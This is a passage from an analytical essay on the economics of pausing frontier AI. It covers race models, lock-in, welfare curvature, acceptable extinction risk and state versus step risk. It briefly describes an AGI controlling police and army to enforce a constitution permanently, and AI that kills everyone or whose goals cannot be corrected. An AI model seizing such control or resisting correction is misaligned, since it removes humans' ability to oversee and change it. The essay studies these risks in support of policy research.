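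Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule would slow the race. He again assumes that development at full speed takes 18 months, this time with three competing companies. A rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months. That payoff leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. If only one company slowed to the rule's pace, its rivals would also slow down, but not to that pace.

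In Gan's model, companies rush mostly because they are competing for the prize. If every company immediately published all its research on making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

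### When an outcome becomes permanent

A different leading country in 2035 might matter only for a while if countries keep rising and declining as they have throughout history, but advanced AI might end that pattern. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) draws on a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is *locked in* at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature need not stay constant, because a country could keep changing within a range that earlier events had fixed.

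Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a government could make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. It would regularly use the original version to check whether later versions still had the same goals. Rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify the other's AI systems.

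Past rulers could not keep their values in power indefinitely, partly because they died and could not control what their successors valued. MacAskill says people could do so if they lived much longer or could choose the values of the AI systems and children they create. Inventions and foreign rivals have also destabilized governments, but this would happen less often once most discoveries had been made or one country dominated the rest.

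A government could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can be confident of staying in power for ten years. It uses that time to secure another 20 years, and then those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The decisive moment could then come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely possible futures differ in value) by about a third. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. These are personal judgments, and a sceptic could accept his mechanisms but think lock-in much less likely. Delay also matters less if the same group would reach the decisive moment with the same values a few years later.

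### Odds against years of output

If lock-in is possible, even a small effect of delay on the odds of a good outcome can matter more than the lost output. Ord finds that if humanity would otherwise last a million years, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving the near future. The same reasoning applies when humanity survives but some outcomes are much better than others.

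Suppose humanity will spend *T* years at one of two ceilings, and the worse is a fraction *b* as good as the better. A one-year delay loses at most one year at the better ceiling. If the delay also raises the probability of reaching the better ceiling by *q*, the expected gain is worth *q* × (1 − *b*) × *T* years there, so the delay at least breaks even when *q* is 1/((1 − *b*)*T*). With a 2 percent discount rate and an endless future, the delay loses at most about 2 percent of the better future's value, so it at least breaks even when *q* is about 0.02/(1 − *b*).

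| How good the worse future is, relative to the better | Rise needed, 1,000-year future | Rise needed, million-year future | Rise needed, endless future discounted at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good | 0.2 percentage points | 0.0002 points | 4 points |
| Nine tenths as good | 1 point | 0.001 points | 20 points |
| 99 percent as good | 10 points | 0.01 points | no rise is enough |

Someone who does not discount the future and expects it to be long should care much more about how a delay affects the odds of a better future than about the lost year, even if the possible futures differ in value by only 1 percent. The argument is weaker for someone who discounts at 2 percent.

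The same figures apply if delay makes the better future less likely, so they are not in themselves an argument for delay. They also apply only if the difference between the two futures lasts. If the worse future would eventually become the better one, delay would gain only a temporary improvement.

### Why waiting might improve the outcome

More time could allow safety research to advance before companies build the most capable systems. It could also give more people a say. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's case for moving quickly is based on what is best for people alive today, which is not the same as what they would agree to. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according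 to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Governments could also use the time to make lock-in less likely. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists slowing down AI's rapid self-improvement among the ways to keep humanity's options open, alongside preventing dictatorship and making commitments explicitly temporary. Slower progress would make a lead of a few months less likely to be decisive. It would also give courts, legislatures and international bodies more time to decide who controls advanced AI.

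These benefits depend on how people use the time. A government could use three more years to build checks on its own power or to remove them.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Development might move underground or to less cooperative countries, and parties to an agreement might cheat. If governments exempted national security, armies could take over development from civilian companies and pursue it less openly, with more emphasis on destructive uses. A campaign might also intensify the race by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

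A pause could also cause political problems. Enforcing it could require controls strong enough to push the world towards totalitarianism. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without reducing the danger, and a recession might make people see politics as a fight over limited resources. Campaigners could become extreme, or AI companies could unite against safety researchers. If a pause came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If nobody heeded the warnings and no disaster followed, people might stop taking safety seriously.

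Bostrom also worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to someone who resolves to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. People who are neither old nor sick may also favour a delay of decades, after which a new generation in charge may have its own reasons to wait.

Some supporters of a pause reply that much of the list describes pauses that failed, and that this does not show racing is better. They also think that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but would not be now. They argue that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control for now. A well-designed pause, they say, would also cover chips and algorithms, which would prevent an abrupt restart. They add that the economy prospered before advanced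 AI, so a pause need not cause lasting pessimism.

The reply about failed pauses is only partly convincing, because governments choose policies without knowing whether they will succeed. If a ban has a one in three chance of driving work into secret programmes, a comparison of banning and racing should include that risk, along with the risk that racing leads to a catastrophe or a dictatorship. The comparison with nuclear material is stronger while advanced AI needs enormous data centres. Bostrom notes that a long enough pause could end with dangerous models running on ordinary consumer hardware, which would be far harder to control.

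The form of a pause matters as much as its length. Bostrom compares three.

| Kind of pause | What would end it | Who might take the lead | Bostrom's main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company slows down alone | A competitor catches up | The nearest competitor | Leads are only a few months, so there is little time to use |
| A government moratorium | A decision by that government | Foreign companies, or an exempt military | Bureaucracy, concentrated power and a ban that lasts too long |
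| An international ban | Agreement between governments | Countries that refuse to join, or secret programmes | A permanent ban, and a global enforcement system that becomes oppressive |

He finds the first relatively attractive because it is self-limiting, but it is also the most likely to let someone else take the lead. Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded companies in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an agreement protects everyone's position better, but it also leaves no competitor to end a pause that has gone on too long. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were about to appear, Bostrom thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

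Enforcement could also become harder near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying research slows competitors during development but causes instability in the final stage, when one of them could break away. It proposes making companies liable for harm and sharing the prize, so that winning alone is worth less.

### What would show that timing matters

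Ord notes that farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so a delay in any one region would probably not have prevented it. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, and scholars still debate whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it had not begun as it did. AI resembles farming in that several companies have reached similar abilities within months of each other. This suggests the technology would still arrive after a delay, though different people might control it.

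The chip controls on China offer a test of whether a delay can change how AI develops. If Chinese developers kept building smaller, open models once they had plenty of chips, instead of returning to the usual methods, a few years of scarcity would have changed their direction and not just delayed them. Comparing them with American companies might not settle the question, because each side learns from the other's models.

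Researchers could also measure how much a follower depends on the leader. If leading companies stopped publishing and prevented others from copying their models, but competitors kept up their pace, Gan's 81 percent would be too high, and a pause would use up a lead sooner than he estimates. It would also help to see how competitors respond when one company postpones a model. If they slowed down too, the postponement would delay the whole field, but if they used the time to overtake the company, the main effect would be a change of leader.

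Governments could best learn whether they can end a pause by trying a short one with a fixed end date and published conditions for extending it. If they lifted it on time, Bostrom's fear of a pause that never ends would seem less justified. If they extended it without new evidence of danger, a longer pause would be much more likely to lead to a different future.

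## How much is later abundance worth to people who are already well off?

In the example of a one-year pause that only postpones a rise in output to 100 times its present level, the economy loses 99 times its present annual output. That figure counts every dollar equally, whoever receives it. People who are already comfortable gain less from each further dollar, so the welfare loss is smaller, possibly much smaller.

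### Why utility may have an upper limit

*Marginal utility* is the welfare a person gets from a little extra consumption. In the standard formula it equals *c*^(−γ), where *c* is consumption as a multiple of what the average American consumes today and γ is the curvature of utility. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

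Adding up marginal utility from today's level to a higher level *c* gives the total gain in welfare:

gain = ln *c*, if γ = 1

gain = (1 − *c*^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1), otherwise

With γ at 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility, however rich people already are, so utility has no upper bound. With γ at 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so no number of doublings can add more than 1. For any γ above 1, the gains from successive doublings shrink and total at most 1/(γ − 1).

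To judge whether a gain of 1 is large, Jones compares it with the value of a year of life. A typical estimate values an American life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, by the same reckoning, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death.

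On this scale, being dead counts as 0 and a year of life today counts as 6. The table gives the value of a year at higher levels of consumption.

| Consumption, relative to today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 100 times | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.49995 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

The average American already has 86 percent of the highest possible welfare if γ is 2, and 92 percent if it is 3.

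### What risk would abundance be worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones uses two models to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. The model treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, after which consumption stays constant. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

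One more year of AI permanently raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of losing everything. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because at ten times the expected loss equals the gain. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, and that multiple rises as people get richer, because they value extra consumption less.

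With γ at 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* years' consumption, which reaches ten when consumption is 55 times today's. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or one in three. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years' consumption, which reaches ten when people are only 57 percent richer. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance of extinction.

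The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should run the AI only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is.

Jones's first model also has no growth without AI. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, let the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. In one of his cases with logarithmic utility, this cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

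In Jones's second model, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. With AI, it either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, but people face a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The effective discount rate is 2 percent, half of it from ordinary mortality. With γ at 2, a future with constant consumption would be worth 6/0.02, or 300. Growth of 2 percent makes the future worth 325, growth of 10 percent makes it worth 342, and infinite consumption makes it worth 7/0.02, or 350. Growth of 2 percent therefore brings half the gain over constant consumption that infinite consumption would. Moving from 2 percent growth to infinite consumption is worth an extinction risk of at most 25/350, or 7.1 percent.

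| γ | Acceptable one-time risk for 10% growth | Acceptable one-time risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 1, any risk of extinction short of certainty would be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. The 93 percent figure depends on consumption that no economy could provide. With γ at 1.01, the upper limit of welfare is 106, and getting halfway there would take about 10^30 times today's consumption. If consumption grew in proportion to energy use, the light of every star in the Milky Way would not be enough to support that. If consumption instead rose immediately to 100 times today's level and then stopped growing, the acceptable risk at γ = 1 would be 34 percent.

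When γ is above 1, the size of the boom hardly matters. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights, in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024), that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite.

All these figures come from Jones's 2023 working paper. He published the article in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Jones 2024, *The AI Dilemma*). Houlden's summary describes a reworked second model, in which a government can discount future generations' welfare at a different rate from the one people apply to their own later years. When γ is close to 1, the government would still accept almost certain catastrophe in exchange for infinite consumption.

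### How close to the limit are people now?

Growiec and Prettner (2026) compared several AI futures by total welfare in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reached much stricter limits. They assume growth of 1.75 percent a year without advanced AI. In their main case, growth rises to 30 percent a year once AI can do all economically valuable work and has taken over the main decisions. That case uses a discount rate of 3 percent and a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic.

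In some of the futures considered, AI has the wrong goals and kills everyone immediately. In others, it starts out well but causes extinction decades later, for example because its goals no longer suit changed circumstances and nobody can correct them. The table shows what a planner who wants to maximize welfare would accept in each case.

| γ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, the earliest acceptable date |
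|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They also find that if the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in their main case never chooses AI.

Even with γ at 1, the planner would accept an 87.5 percent cut in people's consumption in every future year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. At 30 percent growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so the cut would put people about seven years behind on the same path.

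Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent is lower than Jones's results mainly because they set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, not because of curvature. With the same γ, discount rate and growth rates, Jones's value of a year of life would make a risk of about 16 percent acceptable. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At γ = 1.5, people would then already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible welfare, so more consumption could add almost nothing. On Jones's scale, they have 75 percent.

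Their starting point is hard to defend because it implies that, if the average American consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year. If life stopped being worth living at a hundredth of today's consumption, the acceptable risk in their main case would be about 6 percent. Under either assumption, their broader conclusion holds that the planner should accept far less risk when utility has an upper limit.

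Whether a more patient planner accepts more or less risk depends on γ. With 30 percent growth and a γ of 1, Growiec and Prettner find that lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 88 percent, because the planner cares more about a distant future that AI makes ever richer. With a γ of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. Utility then has an upper limit, so the distant future is about equally good with or without AI, and a patient planner cares mostly that people survive to see it.

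### The cost of one year's delay

Under a pure time shift, people lose a year at the final level of welfare and gain a year at today's. If consumption per person rises 100-fold along with output, the loss is

loss = u(100) − u(1)

where u(*c*) is the value of a year at consumption *c*. Dividing by 6 converts the loss into present years of life. The calculation for γ = 1 is ln 100 / 6 = 4.61/6 = 0.77. For γ = 2 it is (1 − 1/100)/6 = 0.99/6 = 0.17, and for γ = 3 it is 0.49995/6 = 0.08.

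| γ | Loss per person, final consumption 100 times today's | Loss per person, final consumption 1,000 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a dollar is worth the same to everyone) | 16.5 years of present life | 166.5 years |
| 1 | 0.77 years, or nine months | 1.15 years |
| 2 | 0.17 years, or two months | 0.17 years |
| 3 | 0.08 years, or one month | 0.08 years |

The ceiling on output, which physical limits leave very uncertain, therefore matters far less for welfare than for output. Raising it tenfold increases the welfare loss by half if γ is 1, and by about 1 percent if γ is 2.

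The speed of growth also matters less when the loss from delay is measured in welfare instead of output. With γ at 2, welfare rises in a straight line on the hyperbolic path to 100 times present output. At a 2 percent discount rate, delaying that path by a year loses the equivalent of 44 days of present life, compared with 36 days for delaying steady growth of 3 percent. Measured in output, the first loss was nearly five times the second.

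If γ, the curvature of utility, is well above 1, even a permanent drop in output is a small loss to people who are already well off. An economy whose growth jumps from 2 to 10 percent one year late stays about 8 percent poorer forever than it would have been. With γ at 1, this gap is equivalent to each person losing five days of present life in every future year, however rich people become. With γ at 2, the loss is five days a year at today's consumption but little more than an hour a year once people are 100 times richer, and it totals about 48 days over all future years without discounting.

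### Who would get the gains?

These numbers are for the average American, and poorer people would gain much more. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $8,000 a year, a fifth of the American average, gains five times as much welfare from a 100-fold rise in consumption as the average American does, and so loses five times as much from a year's delay. Raising this person's consumption to $40,000 a year adds four times as much welfare as raising an average American's from $40,000 to $4 million, for less than a hundredth of the money.

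Jones also expects people in the poorest countries, and Americans on low incomes, to accept more risk for faster growth than rich people would. In his first model with γ at 2, someone with average American consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept up to 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 percent. People in rich and poor countries could therefore disagree about a pause even if they agreed about the danger.

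Jones's formula becomes unreliable for the very poor. With γ at 2, it gives a negative value to life on less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average American consumption, as if people that poor would be better off dead. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. The formula fits what Americans pay to avoid risk, but it can't measure how much the poorest people would gain from growth.

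The welfare lost to a delay depends most on whether the gains would reach poor people. If AI mainly made rich people richer, a delay would lose little welfare at a γ of 2 or more. The gains might also reach poor countries late even without a delay, as in Latham-Proença's model of late adoption. Speeding up adoption by a year could then be worth more than avoiding a year's pause in developing new models. A pause that left existing models in use would still allow faster adoption.

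New products tend to reach richer people first. According to *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017), annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for American households earning above $100,000 a year than for those earning under $30,000. As richer households came to spend more, companies introduced more new products for them, and the extra competition held down the prices of the products they already bought. At that rate, the prices poorer households pay would rise about 21 percent relative to those richer households pay over 30 years.

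Economists can model a planner who cares about equality. Growiec and Prettner describe one who counts only the worst-off person. For that planner, a delay would lose nothing unless AI would have helped the poorest. Growiec and Prettner leave inequality out of their calculations.

### Could new products raise the limit?

The upper limit on utility holds only if people get more of the same products they have now. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only product is horses. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. Most people would still rather have a middle-class life today than any number of horses, because horses can't make up for the lack of modern medicine. New products must therefore have raised the limit.

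In Trammell's model, people spread their spending *C* evenly over a range of products of size *L*. With γ at 2, welfare is *L* − *L*²/*C*, which is always less than *L*. If *L* is 1 and *C* is 10, welfare is 0.9. Multiplying spending by 100 raises it only to 0.999. Doubling the range of products with no extra spending raises it to 1.6.

Only products that do something new have this effect. Trammell's counterexample is a double-sized loaf of bread, which gives people nothing they could not get by buying two ordinary loaves. Standard growth models treat all new products somewhat like this bread, because they assume that enough of the old goods can always replace the new ones. In the abstract of his 2023 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell concludes that such models usually understate how much growth improves welfare.

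If AI would speed up the invention of truly new products, a one-year delay would postpone the rise in the limit on welfare. With γ at 2, the loss could then be much more than two months of present life, depending on how far the limit eventually rose. Trammell thinks welfare per person might even grow without bound, but he calls his thoughts preliminary. Ordinary research also leads to new products, so a delay would hold back only those that need advanced AI. A higher limit would also make the future more valuable, so people would lose more if a catastrophe ended it.

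### How well does anyone know γ?

Economists estimate γ from decisions such as how much people save and what risks they take with their money. These decisions rarely involve becoming even ten times richer. American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and Americans today are about 50 times richer than people in the poorest countries, so economists could not have observed a 100-fold rise.

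The choice of γ matters much more for large increases in consumption than for small ones. Doubling the average American's consumption adds 0.69 to the value of a year if γ is 1 and 0.5 if γ is 2. A 100-fold rise adds 4.6 times as much at γ = 1 as at γ = 2. At Growiec and Prettner's value of 1.5, delaying that rise by a year would be as bad as losing 0.3 years of life at present consumption, which is between the losses at γ = 1 and γ = 2.

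Different decisions also suggest different values of γ. People often hold bonds although shares earn much more on average, which suggests a high γ, but they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, which suggests a low one. The standard formula uses one value for both kinds of decision. Growiec and Prettner note that it is not obvious that the same value should also describe how humanity ought to treat a risk of extinction.

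Trammell's model offers one explanation. If people expect new products, they have a reason to save even though they will be richer. The range of products must then grow at

growth of range = growth of consumption × (1 − γ from saving / γ from risk)

For example, if saving suggested a γ of 1.5, risk-taking suggested 3 and consumption grew by 2 percent a year, the range would grow by 1 percent a year and the limit on welfare would double about every 70 years. Trammell does not claim that new products are the main reason for the difference. He also mentions that people may compare themselves with others, and so want more money as everyone else gets richer. In that case, growth would add less to welfare than the low estimates of γ suggest.

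### Longer lives

Extra years of life do not lose value in the way extra consumption does. Someone with no use for a second car can still use another healthy decade. In his second model, Jones considered AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The risk worth taking for infinite consumption then rises from 7.1 to 30 percent if γ is 2, and from 2.6 to 27 percent if γ is 3. For 10 percent growth, the new figures are almost as high, at 29 and 26.5 percent, because nearly all the benefit now comes from longer lives.

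The effect is even stronger with less discounting. Jones calculated that a planner would accept a risk of up to 91 percent, even with γ at 3, if the discount rate were low enough to make the far future count almost fully. Without the improvement in mortality, the limit would be under 1 percent.

The same assumptions imply a much larger loss from delay if AI would halve the death rate. In each year of delay, an extra 0.5 percent of people would die, each losing an average of 200 further years. That averages one year of life per person, six times the loss from postponing the 100-fold rise in consumption with γ at 2. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the average loss falls to about 72 days.

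Jones's high figures for acceptable risk also depend on treating the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. He notes that many people consider extinction worse and would therefore accept less risk. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because children can replace the people who die but nobody could replace humanity.

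Jones assumed that AI would halve mortality to show how much that would matter, and he did not estimate how likely it is. The benefit would take time to arrive because new treatments need trials, and researchers could keep using existing models to look for treatments during a pause. If most medical progress came from existing models, a pause on stronger ones would delay little of it. But if the largest gains required much more capable AI, the years of life lost by waiting could outweigh all the lost consumption.

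## Does waiting lower the risk of catastrophe?

Delaying AI deprives people of some of the better and longer lives they would otherwise have had, so a delay needs some benefit to justify it. Supporters of delay mainly hope it will lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Going slower does not automatically lower that risk, and it raises the risk from some dangers.

### Time in danger and steps into it

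*State risk* builds up the longer people stay in a dangerous condition. While countries keep large nuclear arsenals, for example, each year brings some chance of nuclear war. *Step risk* comes from each advance, however slowly people make it. If switching on a new kind of AI carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, switching on the same system ten years later would too. A delay therefore adds to state risk but leaves step risk unchanged, unless people use the time to make the step safer or learn something that changes their minds about taking it.

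Step risk may also depend on the speed of progress. An early version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes yearly step risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the risk in each year but halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and doubles the total. That could happen if companies tried many new systems at once and had no time to apply the lessons of one to the next.

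Suppose that reaching safe, advanced AI takes ten years at full speed, with a total step risk of 9 percent. Until then, the world also faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year from other dangers, such as nuclear war, which advanced AI would end. The table shows the sum of the two risks, ignoring their small overlap.

| Pace of development | Years needed | State risk | Total risk if ζ = 1 | Total risk if ζ = 2 |
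|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| One-year pause, then full speed | 11 | 1.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| One-year pause, then a year at double speed | 10 | 1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Half speed | 20 | 2% | 11% | 6.5% |
| A third of full speed | 30 | 3% | 12% | 6% |
| A tenth of full speed | 100 | 10% | 19% | 10.9% |

A one-year pause followed by development at the old pace lowers neither state risk nor step risk. If ζ is 2, the pause does harm when companies hurry to make up the lost year, as they might with a surplus of computing power. A slower pace throughout reduces step risk, but only if ζ is above 1. The safest pace here is a third of full speed, because any slower pace would add more state risk than the step risk it removed. These figures leave out anything people learn or build while they wait.

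### Why faster progress could be safer

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that earlier work on growth and risk assumed a world without growth would be perfectly safe. It would not be if dangerous technologies already exist. In their simplest model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe, and

total risk = the sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

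The chance that humanity survives is e^(−total risk), where total risk is the risk at each moment added up over all time. Faster progress lowers total risk because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If technology never became safe, total risk would be infinite and a catastrophe would be certain at any speed, though faster progress could make it happen sooner.

Later levels of technology may be safer because people will be richer when they reach them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, a planner divides what the economy could produce between consumption and safety. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. Trammell and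 Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1.

In the 2024 version's example, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself, and jumping ten years ahead raises that to 65.7 percent. Permanently doubling the growth rate would raise it to at least 81 percent, because people would spend half as long at each level of technology. Halving the growth rate would lower it to at most 42 percent.

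These differences take centuries to build up. After its peak, the yearly risk in the illustration takes about 170 years to halve. If technology stopped at today's level forever, the risk would stay at 0.1 percent a year, and humanity would be safer than with continued progress for roughly the first three centuries and less safe after that. A one-year halt adds one year at 0.1 percent risk, which lowers the chance of survival by less than 0.07 percentage points.

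Wealth also has little effect on risk over short periods. In the illustration, a one-year delay in the jump to 10 percent growth would leave a society 8 percent poorer. If it were already paying for safety, its yearly risk would be about 0.1016 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at 0.1 percent a year to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe is higher, at one in six over the coming century, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh. That averages 0.18 percent a year, but it includes the danger from AI, which would not stay the same during a pause.

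### When faster progress adds to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state several exceptions to their argument. One is that if ζ is above 1, faster growth raises step risk, so the safest growth rate is finite. The latest version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that this rate is positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". They think it may easily be high, but it can also be far below the present rate. The safest rate is a third of full speed in the table above, and it would be a tenth if step risk at full speed were 100 times as large as state risk.

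Safety spending can make speed less dangerous. In the 2024 version, once society spends on safety, a brief acceleration raises total step risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the risk falls when people give up consumption. In the illustration, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, so the limit is 5. The limit is this high partly because each safety measure in the model covers every experiment under way, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this assumption does not fit protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself.

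Their result also concerns all technology moving together, whereas a pause in AI would hold back only one technology. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of research in general. They also give an example in which safety improves over time regardless of technology, as it might if laws and institutions needed time to mature. Risk at each moment is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. Total risk is finite if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but if an acceleration makes it grow faster than that, total risk becomes infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

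The argument from wealth assumes that governments spend the right amount on safety. Leigh expects them to spend too little, because one country's precautions protect every other country, and most people who would benefit have not been born. Companies also earn more by making technology powerful than by making it safe, since safety work helps their rivals too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that slowing down would lower total risk only if there were "a policy failure severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching high safety spending sooner.

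The philosopher David Thorstad criticised a 2020 version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, in which consumption drives the risk. According to a forum summary of Thorstad's paper, he thinks technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, in which case the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, but still assumes that a society could lower the risk by holding consumption constant and putting all its extra output into safety. Where Growiec and Prettner let AI's yearly risk rise with consumption, getting richer only adds to the danger.

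### Learning before it is too late to turn back

Waiting can also lower risk by letting people learn what a technology does before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. The harm is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

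A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the value of the output it would lose and the damage it would go on causing.

In their example, people initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster lies ahead. If one does, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the new technology get stuck, each causing damage worth one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The table applies their formula to these figures.

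| Years since the technology appeared | Belief that a disaster lies ahead | Sectors that should use it, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use it, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

After the first two decades, the faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because its potential for harm grows faster and waiting a few years loses a smaller share of its total value. With improvement of 3.8 percent a year and a discount rate of 4 percent, its output a century from now counts for about 82 percent as much as its output today, so most of its value lies in the distant future. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with the output, the faster-improving technology should instead spread faster.

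Companies adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

This case for patience assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that the technology keeps improving while sectors wait. The model therefore supports adopting AI slowly, whereas most of the proposals from 2026 would slow the development of new AI models while people keep using existing ones. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2024) argues that if people learn about harms mainly from use, early adoption is valuable for what it teaches them, and the case for it is stronger when they can reverse it.

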